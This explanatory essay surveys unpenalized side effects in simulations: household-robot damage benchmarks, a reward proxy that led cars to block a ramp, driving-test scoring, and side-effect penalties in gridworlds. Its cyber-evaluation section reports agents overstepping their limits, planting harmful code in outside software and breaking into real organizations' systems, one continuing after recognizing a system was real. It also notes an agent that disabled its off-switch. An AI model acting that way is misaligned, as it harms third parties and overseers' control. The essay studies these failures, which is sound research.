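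A real bottle has no health value, so the group judged safety by what they could see, such as a toppled bottle or water on the laptop. The trials are good evidence that filtering by simulated health prevents obvious accidents, but they don't establish that a loss of 30 health points corresponds to any particular amount of real damage.

### Dropping the plate

The reinforcement learning experiments are more directly about incentives. In Place Plate, the robot starts with a plate in its gripper above a counter and has to put it on a target. The task reward at each step is minus the distance to the target, with a large bonus for success. With only this reward, the robot learned to drop the plate, because that was the quickest way to bring it closer to the target. Almost none of its attempts were safe, compared with more than 80 per cent for another policy that the group trained from scratch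 with the damage term at a weight of 2.

As a rough calculation, suppose the bonus is 300, as in a similar task of theirs, and lowering the plate gently takes 20 steps longer than dropping it. With their discount factor of 0.99 per step, the delay reduces the value of the bonus by about 55. The plate loses 10 health points for each newton above its threshold of 50, so if the penalty uses health points directly, each excess newton in a one-step impact reduces the reward by 20. Dropping the plate then stops being worthwhile once the load exceeds the threshold by about 3 newtons. With a much smaller w, the robot would have kept dropping plates, just as the walking robot in the landing-speed example stayed at full speed when the wear penalty was small.

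The other two experiments started from policies already trained by imitation. In Move Cup of Water, a policy trained on 25 safe and 25 unsafe demonstrations completed the task every time, but safely only 20 per cent of the time. Further training with the damage term raised the safe rate to 100 per cent. In the cereal box task, the safe rate rose from 13 to 33 per cent, and damage fell while the task reward stayed about the same.

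These results look more like indifference. The robot could do the task safely with little or no loss of task reward, but nothing in the original policy's training favored doing so. The evidence is weaker than it was for the plate because the group compared each policy with its earlier version rather than with one given the same extra training on the task reward alone. The modest result on the cereal box may be due to the training method, which left the original network unchanged and only learned which random starting values to feed it. The method could therefore only select among movements the network already produced.

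### GR00T and the microwave door

Many recent household robots run on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce the robot's movements. Balaji and colleagues tested GR00T, a model of this kind from Nvidia, without training it further. These are five of the eight tasks:

| Task | Completed | Completed safely | Average health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open microwave door (OmniGibson) | 92% | 4% | 34 |
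| Ignite wood (OmniGibson) | 60% | 0% | 8 |
| Open single door (RoboCasa) | 92% | 32% | 51 |
| Turn on microwave (RoboCasa) | 92% | 12% | 41 |
| Move item from counter to microwave (RoboCasa) | 20% | 20% | 29 |

The group says it ran 30 episodes per task, but all the percentages are multiples of 4, which fits 25 episodes. If it ran 25, GR00T opened the microwave door in 23 runs and did so safely in one. The definition of "safely" is stricter here than in the imitation experiments, since any damage disqualifies a run. The average health of 34 suggests the damage was severe enough that the stricter definition made little difference.

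In the last row, every completed run was safe, but average health was only 29. The damage must have happened in the failed runs, so a robot can do a lot of harm that the gap between the two completion rates doesn't measure.

These figures show how much a task-only score leaves out, since a robot that almost always damaged something would have scored 92 per cent. They aren't evidence that GR00T had learned to exploit the missing damage score, because the group used it off the shelf. They also don't estimate how often robots break things in ordinary housework, because the group designed most OopsieBench tasks to have an easy but risky solution alongside a careful one. The online catalogue, RobIn Lab's *OopsieBench*, has a safe and an unsafe example for most of the tasks.

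### Benchmarks that list the hazards

Earlier safety benchmarks usually require someone to write down the hazards of each task. Balaji and colleagues mention Safety Gym, which penalizes a simulated robot for hitting obstacles or coming too close to them, and HASARD, which is based on the game *Doom* and penalizes hazards such as lava. Several benchmarks for robot arms are similar. *SafeManip* (2026) checks existing household tasks against hand-written rules, including one on cross-contamination, while *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) builds new tasks around categories of hazard. *SafeStage* (2026) gives the example of a robot putting a hammer into a bin with a fragile object. Whether this is safe depends on the hammer's path and what it touches, so the evaluators write conditions specific to the task.

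*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies eight types of safety rule to existing tasks. A run is unsafe if, for example, a contact force exceeds 200 newtons, the robot moves a bystander object by more than 5 mm, or it tilts something it is carrying by more than 15 degrees. A rule applies only where it makes sense, so the robot may tilt a bottle to put it in a wine rack. Of the successful runs on RoboCasa tasks, between 38 and 56 per cent broke at least one rule, depending on the policy. More successful policies were not safer. In a group of five, the success rate ranged from 43 to 82 per cent, but the share of safe runs stayed close to half.

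Fan and colleagues suggest that this happens because the policies learn to reduce errors in their movements or final positions, and neither includes contact force. This is another case of indifference, and a further experiment supports that explanation. They paired safe and unsafe successful runs by the same model, then trained the model to prefer the safe run in each pair. The share of safe runs rose from 85.0 to 90.8 per cent on average, while success fell by less than one percentage point. Some violations may be harder to remove. When the task was to move something from a drawer to the counter, every successful run by every policy broke a rule, so either the task requires the contact or the rule is too strict.

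A limit of 200 newtons applies equally to an egg and a pan. DamageSim can distinguish them without new rules for each task, but someone has to choose numbers for each object. It covers only the objects and types of damage that its users have selected, so it isn't a general side-effect penalty. In the pouring task, for instance, the published fluid parameters cover the laptop and the robot but not the floor. RoboCasa doesn't model heat or water, so DamageSim can detect thermal and fluid damage only in OmniGibson. A robot that gets wet while turning on a tap can therefore count as damaged in OmniGibson but not in RoboCasa.

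### Where the thresholds come from

Balaji and colleagues recommend starting with the parameters of a similar object and adjusting them until the results look reasonable. They treat this as part of describing the environment, but it also involves deciding how much each loss matters, because a single w gives a destroyed wineglass the same penalty as a destroyed laptop.

They expect that language models could supply many of the numbers. Kiemel, Öztop and Asfour tried something close to this in *Damage Risk Quantification for Robot Collisions Using Vision-Language Models*. They showed models 100 images of objects or substances about to collide with a robot and asked them to rate the risk of damage from 0 to 10. The ratings were plausible across eight categories of object but varied between models, and a rating of 7 would still need to be converted into newtons.

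Park, In and colleagues (2026), in *ManiPhysicsBench*, calculate the thresholds from physics instead. They collected the dimensions and material properties of 91 objects, mostly from published measurements. After each simulated run, they apply increasing force to a detailed model of the object, at the places where the gripper touched it, until the model cracks or dents too far. This gives a threshold for that particular grip. They checked their eggshell model against real half-shells, and it predicted the breaking loads to within 8 to 21 per cent.

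Ten publicly available models, tested on a simulated WidowX arm, completed the egg task in 45 per cent of attempts on average, but kept the egg intact in under 1 per cent. With cherry tomatoes, the figures were 73 and 65 per cent, and no grip damaged a walnut. For a small plastic cup, the damage threshold depended strongly on where the gripper held it. DamageSim can't represent this, because it uses the same threshold wherever the force acts on a part.

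The models closed the gripper almost completely on everything. Park and colleagues link this to the standard training data, which often records a gripper only as open or closed and so contains no examples of a half-closed grip. They retrained one model with labels for how far to close the gripper on each kind of object. The share of attempts that succeeded without damage rose from 14 to 25 per cent, but overall success fell from 71 to 39 per cent. The retrained model handled boiled potatoes without damage but still never lifted an egg safely. The original model had also learned from a larger mixture of data, so the new labels may not account for the whole difference.

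This method covers squeezing but not drops or impacts, so it wouldn't detect the dropped plate. Park and colleagues haven't yet checked its predictions on a real robot. Both approaches also depend on the contact forces that a rigid-body engine calculates. Fan and colleagues warn that MuJoCo, the engine behind RoboCasa, smooths out brief impacts, so the forces it gives for them are partly artefacts.

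### Broken objects that stay whole

In OopsieVerse, an object's health doesn't affect the physics. An egg with a health of 0 may turn red on the screen, but it keeps its shape, and the robot can carry it to the bowl and complete the task. A broken glass leaves no shards to avoid. Ending the run when an object's health reaches zero keeps a robot from being rewarded for successes that would be impossible in reality, but a policy trained this way still can't learn what to do after an accident.

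Other simulators do let damage change what happens next. *Zero-Shot Adaptation to Robot Structural Damage via Natural Language-Informed Kinodynamics Modeling* (2026) uses BeamNG.tech, a driving simulator that models the elasticity and strength of each part of a vehicle. Its training data records the movements of a simulated vehicle damaged by, among other things, drops from 5 to 15 metres. For household objects, *SceneAgent* (2026) demonstrates jars that shatter on impact and parchment that tears as robot hands pull it from a roll. The parchment's strength is an engineering estimate, so someone still has to choose the numbers even when the physics is more detailed.

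Soft objects are a middle case, because a simulator can compute how far they deform without modelling a break. *SoftVTBench* (2026) tests robots on such objects. In its July version, adding a sense of touch raised the rate of safe success on one set of tasks from 21.4 to 35.6 per cent. The August version has a success measure that requires the deformation to stay within a calibrated tolerance.

Ikemura, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-to-Real Gentle Manipulation of Deformable and Fragile Objects with Stress-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, trained a robot arm to pick up tofu. Their simulator represents the tofu as many particles and computes the stress at each one. To calculate the penalty, they combined the average stress with the median stress of the most stressed tenth of the particles and squared the result. They didn't use the average alone because a firm grip across the whole block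 and a pinch at one corner can have the same average, although the pinch is much more likely to tear the tofu. The maximum stress identifies the pinch but varies too much from run to run.

An arm trained from scratch with this penalty avoided touching the tofu and never picked it up, much as the quiet robots avoided walking when the noise penalty was too strong at the start. After 20 human demonstrations were added to the training, the arm succeeded in 97 per cent of simulated attempts. Its peak stress was about 18,000 pascals, compared with 33,000 for a policy trained with neither the penalty nor the demonstrations. Demonstrations alone reduced the peak only to about 24,000, even though the people who recorded them had tried to be gentle.

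To test the policies on a real arm without wasting food, Ikemura and colleagues replaced the tofu with a foam block soaked in 21 grams of water and weighed it before and after each lift. Both policies picked it up in all ten trials. The policy trained without the penalty or demonstrations squeezed out 42 per cent of the water, compared with 10 per cent for the policy trained with both.

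## Effects on bystanders in traffic, driving and network simulations

The harm from one vehicle's behaviour often falls on people in other vehicles, who had no say in its task and whom its engineers may never hear from. The neighbours below a noisy walking robot are in much the same position. By contrast, when a clumsy household robot breaks eggs or glasses, the loss falls on the household that bought it.

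### The car that stopped on the ramp

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) simulated a highway that cars join from a ramp. Most of the cars followed the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a standard formula for human driving in which each car goes as fast as it can but slows down when it gets too close to the car ahead. The rest were self-driving cars whose acceleration was controlled by a neural network, which received the position and speed of each self-driving car and of the cars directly in front of and behind it.

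The researchers wanted short commutes and little acceleration, because accelerating wastes fuel. They called this the true reward and used it only to judge the results. In training, they used a proxy reward that replaced average commute time with the cars' average speed. The two measures seem interchangeable because faster traffic should shorten commutes.

Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the self-driving car on the ramp and kept it there. The average speed rose because the highway cars, which greatly outnumbered those on the ramp, no longer had to make room for merging cars. But the average commute became much longer because the people on the ramp never reached the highway.

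An invented example shows how both can happen at once. Eighteen cars are on the highway and two are on the ramp, each car has 1.5 km to go, and the simulation ends after ten minutes.

| | Ramp cars merge | Ramp cars wait |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the 18 highway cars | 25 m/s | 30 m/s |
| Speed of the 2 ramp cars | 15 m/s | 0 m/s |
| Average speed | 24 m/s | 27 m/s |
| Average commute | 64 s | at least 105 s |

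Because speed cannot fall below zero, each waiting ramp car lowers the total speed by at most the 15 m/s it would have driven, while its commute time can grow without limit. If the simulation ran for twenty minutes, the average commute would rise to at least 165 seconds, but the average speed would still be 27 m/s.

The reward did not score the delay on the ramp, although the simulator tracked every car and Pan and colleagues could use it to calculate commute times and measure the damage. The reward also encouraged the delay, since holding back two cars let eighteen others speed up. In the example, merging would become the better choice only if a penalty for stopping outweighed 3 m/s of average speed.

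### Larger networks and sudden changes

Pan and colleagues varied the parameter counts of their networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. In the merging task, the proxy reward rose with network size while the true reward fell, and at a certain size the behaviour changed abruptly from merging to blocking. They call such a jump a phase transition, and tests on only the smaller networks would have given little warning of it.

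The jump is odd because standing still on a ramp takes no skill, so the small networks could surely have done it. Pan and colleagues don't explain why they didn't. Perhaps the small networks stopped improving at the first behaviour that worked reasonably well, while the larger ones kept improving until they found one that earned a higher reward. If so, network size matters here because it affects which behaviour training finds, even when the harmful behaviour is simple.

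The precision of the network's commands mattered as well as size. In another test on simulated traffic, the commands were rounded to coarser or finer steps. Finer steps left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward.

The merging task was one of nine faulty rewards in the paper, spread over four environments. Its summary table allows a comparison between rewards that gave a term the wrong weight and rewards that measured the wrong thing or left something out:

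| Fault in the reward | Cases | Cases in which the true reward fell |
|---|---|---|
| A term had the wrong weight | 4 | 1 |
| Another measure replaced the right one, or a cost was missing | 4 | 3 |
| It measured only part of the road | 1 | 1 |

Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, but they fit the landing-speed example, where omitting the wear penalty did far more harm than halving it. The exception in the first row was a reward that penalized lane changes too lightly. In the last row, the reward counted only speeds near the merge. Pan and colleagues compare this to a city that monitors its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets, where the residents are the bystanders.

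### Patients and the public

Two of the other environments also left out a burden on people. In one, a policy sets the level of pandemic restrictions for a simulated population based on Austin, Texas. The proxy reward counted public health and the economy but not political cost. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. But people then had to live under strict rules when they could see few signs of infection, which the researchers argue could provoke unrest.

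In the other, a policy gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The proxy reward included the patient's medical risk but not the monetary cost. Larger networks reduced the risk further but used more insulin, and their treatment was more expensive overall. At the paper's prices of $0.32 for a unit of insulin and $1,350 for an emergency visit, preventing one visit saves money only if it takes fewer than about 4,200 extra units.

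The blocked ramp is a clearer case than either of these, because no driver waiting on it would have chosen to stay there. Many people would choose early restrictions or the safer insulin dose, and Pan and colleagues describe the cheapest treatment as the true goal only for a patient who is short of money.

### Could anyone have noticed in advance?

One way to check a proxy is to measure whether it correlates with the true reward. This would have exposed the faulty proxy in the merging task, where the two were negatively correlated. In the other environments that Pan and colleagues tested, the correlation was positive and often strong, but the true reward could still fall as the neural networks grew.

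The researchers also tried to detect bad policies without using the true reward. They compared each network's actions with those that a small, acceptably behaved network took in the same situations, and measured how much they differed. For the merging task, this small network had a single layer of four hidden units. On that task, the three detectors in the paper's main comparison ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one 53, 55 and 71 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

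Those results are poor for such a drastic change in behaviour, possibly because a car waiting for a gap and a car that will never merge both stand on the ramp with the brake on. They differ in how long they stay there, which the people behind would soon notice.

### Traffic that follows a recording

A score that rewards a car's own progress has the opposite effect to the one on the ramp, pushing the car into gaps it should leave alone. Developers of self-driving cars test their planners, the programs that choose a car's path, in simulators built from recordings of real traffic. In the simplest kind, the tested car follows the path its planner chooses while everyone else repeats their recorded movements.

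Traffic replayed from recordings is realistic until the tested car does something the recorded driver didn't do. The other vehicles then keep following their recorded paths, even when a real driver would brake. *NuPlan* (2021), which introduced a widely used set of driving tests, cites earlier work in which most of the failures in such simulations came from replayed vehicles "naively colliding with the ego vehicle" (the tested car).

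The nuPlan tests therefore include a version in which other vehicles react. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) says these vehicles start with their recorded position and speed, then follow the centre of their lane under the IDM, the formula that controlled most of the cars in the merging experiment. Pedestrians and cyclists do not react, because the designers found their behaviour too uncooperative to model well. *Waymax* (2023) describes another simulator with a built-in IDM option. Under that option, a car keeps to its recorded path and changes only its speed, so it can brake for a car that cuts in but can't swerve around it. Users can replace the formula with their own model.

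*NAVSIM* (2024) describes a faster test that uses replayed traffic only. The planner proposes one path, a controller steers the car along it for four seconds, and the planner gets no chance to correct itself. Researchers still use the original version, and both *S2Planner* (2026) and *MORE* (2026) describe its score:

score = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12

NC stands for "no at-fault collisions" and DAC for staying on the drivable area. These two multiply everything else, so a zero in either makes the whole score zero. EP is the car's progress along its route, relative to what a reference planner could safely achieve. TTC is a check on time to collision, and C is comfort.

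*iPad* (2025), a paper on a planner trained with these scores, describes how they are calculated. NC drops to 0 if the car touches another road user and to 0.5 if it hits a static object. TTC drops to 0 if the car would hit something within one second at its current speed and heading. C, which measures the comfort of the people in the tested car, drops to 0 if the car's sideways acceleration exceeds 4.89 m/s² or if its acceleration changes too abruptly.

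### Who is at fault in a rear-end collision

Replayed cars run into things, so NAVSIM's score ignores collisions for which the tested car isn't responsible, for example when it is standing still. Some rule of this kind is necessary. Suppose the recorded driver went through a yellow light and the planner stops for it. The replayed car behind, which in reality followed the recorded driver through, then drives into the back of the tested car, and the planner shouldn't be marked down for that.

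But excusing the tested car whenever something hits it from behind would also excuse it for forcing its way into a lane. Suppose the tested car is travelling at 15 m/s and moves into the next lane 20 metres ahead of a car doing 25 m/s. In a replay, the second car keeps its speed and hits the first after two seconds. A real driver who immediately braked at 4 m/s², hard enough to throw shopping off the back seat, would match the tested car's speed after 2.5 seconds, with 7.5 metres to spare.

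The next table gives the NAVSIM score for each way of treating this manoeuvre, and for a planner that waits for the other car to pass. The progress values, 1 for the cut-in and 0.8 for waiting, are invented, and the ride is comfortable in every case.

| What happens | NC | TTC | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tested car waits | 1 | 1 | 0.92 |
| It cuts in, someone hits it, and the rule blames the tested car | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
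| The same, but the rule excuses it and the time-to-collision check fails | 1 | 0 | 0.58 |
| The same, but the rule excuses it and the check passes | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| It cuts in and the other driver brakes in time | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

The score in the replay depends on how the rule assigns fault and on whether the time-to-collision check counts a car approaching from behind, so the same manoeuvre can get the worst possible score or the best. Sony's researchers had similar trouble assigning blame in racing.

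The last row matters more because it uses reactive traffic. The other driver brakes, so there is no collision and no fault to assign, and cutting in scores higher than waiting. Making the traffic react removed a false collision, but also the only sign that the planner drove inconsiderately. The simulator now computes how hard the other driver brakes, which the replay did not, but the score doesn't count it.

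The exemption for a stationary car also has a gap, because it would cover a car that pulled out and stopped across another car's path before being hit. Such a car would make little progress, though, so the score does not reward a planner for doing this.

A second version of the test adds checks such as traffic lights, driving direction and keeping to the lane. According to *PlanWAM* (2026), it also does not penalize the planner for failing any check that the recorded human driver failed in the same scene. This makes sense when, for example, a parked lorry forces everyone off the marked road. But if the human came too close to another car, a planner that comes much closer is not penalized on that check either.

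### How much the traffic model changes the score

*CaRL* (2025) compares planners on 1,118 nuPlan simulations, with replayed traffic and with IDM traffic, in which the other cars react. The score runs from 0 to 100 and averages progress, time to collision, respect for the speed limit and comfort. The Diffusion Planner, trained to imitate human drivers, scored 90 in replayed traffic and 83 in reactive traffic. CaRL, trained by reinforcement learning with a simple reward, scored 91.3 and 90.6. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, scored above 92 in both.

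The paper attributes the imitators' losses to training only on recorded traffic. A replay-only test would have missed most of the difference between the Diffusion Planner and CaRL. However, the comparison measures how well each planner's own car fares. It cannot show which planner made other people brake, because neither version of the score counts that.

Reactive traffic is also only as good as the model behind it. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces the IDM with a learned model of how drivers respond, and compares the two on a random set of scenes and a hard one:

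| Driver of the tested car | Random, IDM traffic | Random, learned traffic | Hard, IDM traffic | Hard, learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human path | 75.9 | 94.3 | 68.8 | 85.9 |
| PDM-Closed | 91.6 | 90.6 | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| IDM used as a planner | 72.4 | 70.8 | 62.3 | 57.5 |

In the first row, the tested car repeats exactly what a human driver did on a real road. Although the driving is identical, it scores about 18 points lower in IDM traffic than in learned traffic on the random scenes, and 17 points lower on the hard ones. This difference measures the faults of the traffic, and it is large enough to reverse the ranking. PDM-Closed beats the human on both sets when the other cars follow the IDM, but loses on both when they follow the learned model.

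In one example from the paper, the IDM car coming from the right at a junction always takes the right of way, whatever the tested car does, while the car driven by the learned model adjusts its turn or yields, as a person would.

The more readily simulated drivers give way, the less a planner risks by forcing them to, so the simulation does less to protect bystanders. PDM-Closed does not appear to benefit from this, since it scores lower in the learned traffic, but it follows fixed rules and was not trained there. An optimizer trained for a long time in traffic that always yields would probably learn to exploit the yielding.

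### Counting other people's braking

Even a replay has enough data to calculate at least part of a forced cut-in's effect on the other driver. If a car approaches another with a speed difference of v and a gap of d, it has to brake at v²/(2d) or more to avoid a collision. In the example, that is 10²/(2 × 20), or 2.5 m/s². The formula needs only positions and speeds, which every driving simulator has. An engineer could penalize the planner whenever it makes another car brake harder than some limit, without deciding who would have been at fault.

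In reactive traffic, the engineer could use the actual braking instead, but the result would depend on the driver model. The IDM doesn't include distraction, and a real driver who looks up half a second late has 5 metres less in which to brake and has to brake at about 3.3 m/s².

Fright is harder to infer from a simulation. One driver may be much more frightened than another who brakes equally hard, and a cyclist may not change speed at all when a car passes too closely. In the nuPlan tests, cyclists can't react even in the reactive version. A penalty on close passing would serve as a proxy for fright, but someone would have to decide what distance counts as too close, preferably after asking cyclists.

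### Software agents and other people's computers

Developers also use simulated worlds to test software agents, which are language models that can run programs and use networks. In a common exercise, an agent has to break into a fictional organization's computers, and it succeeds if it finds a hidden piece of text. The bystanders are the people and organizations outside the exercise.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how often agents harm simulated bystanders. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) placed OpenAI models in difficult exercises where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Another language model simulated the rest of the world, so the agents could not reach any real system. OpenAI's filters against harmful cyber activity were off.

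In 29 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra tried to plant harmful code in software belonging to someone outside the exercise. The figure was 6 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 0 for GPT-5.5, which the group tested on fewer scenarios. Some runs ended before the agent could get that far, so longer runs might have given higher rates. But the group wrote the scenarios to provoke this behaviour, so the rates don't estimate how often it happens in ordinary use. Astra may also have acted this way partly because it noticed that its surroundings were simulated. Souly and colleagues consider this possibility the main limitation of their results.

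*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations during tests. This happened in six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed. The models were told that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected to the internet. In one run, code that the agent published ran on 15 real systems. In a later assessment, Anthropic counts four incidents.

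AISI also had an incident that month. In 10 of 122 runs, it found 19 cases of agents acting outside the limits of the test, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, AISI had deliberately switched on live internet access this time so that the agents could download tools, but had meant to authorize attacks only on the simulated networks.

A replayed car in a driving simulation has nobody in it, so a planner can't frighten anyone. In the tests at Anthropic, the organizations that Claude reached were real, but its instructions implied that they couldn't be. An agent that believes the organizations aren't real has little reason to worry about side effects, whatever its training rewarded. That belief doesn't fully explain the models' behavior, because in all four runs of one incident the oldest of the three models recognized that the system was real and continued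 anyway. The newest model stopped when it realized this.

### Were missing penalties to blame?

There isn't enough evidence to count these agents among the optimizers that exploited a gap in their score. The exercises reward an agent for finding the text and, as far as the descriptions go, deduct nothing for harming a stranger. But a test normally measures a model after training, so a penalty missing from the test cannot have shaped the behaviour. It would have to be missing from the rewards used in training, which neither Souly and colleagues nor Anthropic's July report describes.

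The direct way to test whether missing penalties were a cause would be to train two copies of a model, penalize only one for touching systems outside its task, and compare them. Pan and colleagues could do the equivalent with their small networks. Neither the September nor the July report contains such an experiment, so they do not show that missing penalties were a cause. AISI examined the reasons for Mythos 5's behaviour separately, in an October 2026 post.

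Anthropic puts most of the blame on the misconfiguration and on instructions that set no limits on where to look. It considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but says that Mythos 5 went further than it should have and that the company will direct more training at this.

Souly and colleagues tested the effect of the instructions. In the ten scenarios where Astra had misbehaved most often in early trials, they added one line stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Astra then acted against outside targets in 4 of 49 runs, down from 26 of 50. They had not retrained the model or changed a reward, so much of the behaviour depended on what the instructions left open.

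Astra asked for permission before the change in 82 per cent of its runs in these scenarios. Each time it received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and in 44 per cent of the runs it treated this as permission. The simulation also lacks an operator who can refuse, which a designer could add without changing the reward.

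## What side-effect penalties can and cannot detect

In most of the cases so far, engineers noticed a harm, such as a scraped wall or an overheated motor, and then wrote a penalty for it. A general side-effect penalty discourages change of any kind, so engineers should not have to notice each harm first.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates the problem with a robot that has to move a box across a room. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock over a vase of water in its path. A designer who thinks of the vase can penalize breaking it, but the robot could also short out a socket or damage the walls, and listing every possible disruption may not be feasible. Amodei and colleagues expected side effects to be harmful on average, because the current state of a room may already reflect what people want.

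"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests penalizing "change to the environment" but notes that this is hard to define. A robot that has to keep everything as it was at the start will also resist changes that people make. Comparing the result with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing avoids this, but suddenly doing nothing can be dangerous, for example if the robot is carrying a heavy box. The penalty also depends on how the program represents the world. A spinning fan counts as constantly changing if the state includes the angle of its blades, but as constant if the state records only that the fan is on.

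### Three ways to measure a change

Researchers first tested such penalties in gridworlds, small boards on which a simulated agent moves one square at a time. Each penalty needs a baseline state to compare with the actual state, and a measure of the difference between them.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure a change by the states it puts out of reach. Let R(x, s) be γⁿ, where n is the number of steps the agent needs to get from state x to state s, and γ is a discount factor just below 1. If there is no way to get there, R is 0. Then

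penalty = average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(current state, s), 0).

Breaking a vase puts every state in which that vase is intact out of reach. Breaking a second vase puts more states out of reach, so the penalty increases. An older measure depended only on whether the agent could return to the baseline, so it gave the same penalty for one broken vase as for a hundred. The designer multiplies the penalty by a weight β and subtracts the result from the task reward. With a suitable β, an agent will break eggs to make an omelette, which earns a large reward, but won't break a vase to save a few steps.

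Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed attainable utility preservation. This method uses auxiliary tasks, which are extra goals that the agent doesn't pursue but should remain able to pursue. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward, after discounting, that the agent could still earn on auxiliary task i if it took action a in state s. Then

reward = task reward − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, nothing),

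where "nothing" is the action of standing still and λ is the weight. Because of the absolute value, gaining an ability costs as much as losing one. Turner and colleagues wanted this because an agent that stops people from switching it off keeps abilities it would otherwise lose. In their tests, a version that penalized only losses disabled its off-switch, while the full version left it alone.

The auxiliary tasks can be random. With 30 random tasks, the full version passed all five of the group's gridworld tests, and five tasks were enough in one of them. Turner and colleagues think this works because many goals depend on the same things. A broken machine, for instance, makes it harder for a factory to make any product that uses it.

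In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) replace the penalty with a bonus for remaining able to do other tasks later. Each future task i is to reach some state, and the designer gives it a probability F(i). In a world without randomness, the bonus at the end of the current task is

β × Σ F(i) × γ^max(nᵢ, nᵢ′),

where nᵢ is the number of steps the agent would need for task i, and nᵢ′ is the number it would need if it had done nothing so far. If the agent needs three steps and an idle one would need five, the agent gets credit for five, so it gains nothing by moving closer than the idle agent. If it has broken a vase that the task requires, it gets no credit. The paper shows that this creates the same incentives as the reachability penalty.

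An agent without the bonus caused one side effect per episode on the simplest boards and three on the largest. Calculating the bonus exactly prevented all side effects on the boards where the calculation could run, but it ran out of memory on the largest. A neural network that approximated the bonus reduced the average there from 3 to 1.04, and from 1 to 0.12 on a board with a single vase.

The baseline matters as much as the measure. These gridworld examples show how each of the usual choices can go wrong:

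| Baseline | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| The state at the start | Take sushi off a restaurant's conveyor belt so that a customer can't eat it |
| The state if the agent had never acted | Rescue a vase from a conveyor belt for a reward, then put it back to break |
| The state if the agent had skipped its latest action | Leave a door open so that the wind knocks over a vase |

In the door example, the agent has to open the door to do its task. The penalty for the coming damage applies when the door opens, whether or not the agent closes it afterwards. From then on the broken vase is part of the baseline, so the agent has no reason to close the door. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) still uses this stepwise baseline and combines it with a penalty on the average drop in a set of imagined task values.

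### SafeLife, 2019 and 2020

In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) built a harder test from Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent walks around the grid and adds or removes living cells. It earns three points for each cell it creates in a marked area and one for each red cell it removes. Green patterns don't affect the score, but many are fragile and fall apart when the agent disturbs them.

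To measure the damage, SafeLife runs the board for 1,000 steps after the agent has finished, and does the same with a copy of the board in which the agent never acted. It then calculates how far the green cells would have to move to turn one average board into the other. Agents trained only on the score caused 30 to 50 per cent less damage early in training, as they learned to concentrate on their task. Further training made them more efficient but did not reduce the damage.

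Wainwright and Eckersley also tried a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting value. At the best weight, the agents still did a lot of damage, and at higher weights they did nothing. Some boards contain "spawners", which keep producing new cells at random. The penalty also applied to this natural growth, so an agent would destroy the spawners to stop them from changing the board.

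Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried attainable utility preservation on SafeLife. The agent first wandered at random for 100,000 steps, and the group trained a neural network to compress what it saw on the screen into a single number. That number served as the only auxiliary reward. The table compares the trained agent with one that used the same learning algorithm without a side-effect penalty:

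| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns | 28% | higher |
| Remove patterns | about 75% | about the same |
| Create patterns among more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Create patterns near spawners | 39% | 11% higher |

Surprisingly, a penalty could raise the task reward. Turner and colleagues suggest that it may have guided the agent during training, even though the auxiliary reward was unrelated to the task. They tested the agents on their training boards, so the table doesn't show how well the caution carries over to new ones. Raising the penalty weight from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at still higher weights it stopped moving.

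On the three tasks without spawners, the simple penalty on changed cells caused about as much damage as attainable utility preservation, or less, but it earned less reward. Near spawners, it usually earned no reward.

*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) instead used SafeLife's own side-effect signal to train a separate safety agent that could work across different tasks. Both approaches rely on the simulator containing the green cells, whether the penalty comes from the screen or from the built-in signal.

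### The vase example

Suppose a robot can reach its goal by a four-step path that breaks a vase or a six-step path that doesn't. Each step subtracts 1 from the score, and a side-effect penalty subtracts b if the vase breaks. The shorter path scores −4 − b and the longer path scores −6, so the longer path scores higher when b exceeds 2.

| Simulator | b | Short path | Long path | Robot takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
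| Vase can break | 1 | −5 | −6 | short path |
| Vase can break | 3 | −7 | −6 | long path |
| No vase | 3 | −4 | −6 | short path |
| No vase | 1,000 | −4 | −6 | short path |

The last two rows are the same if the simulator includes the vase but treats it as an object that never breaks or moves. When the robot bumps into it, the vase's simulated state doesn't change, so there is nothing to penalize.

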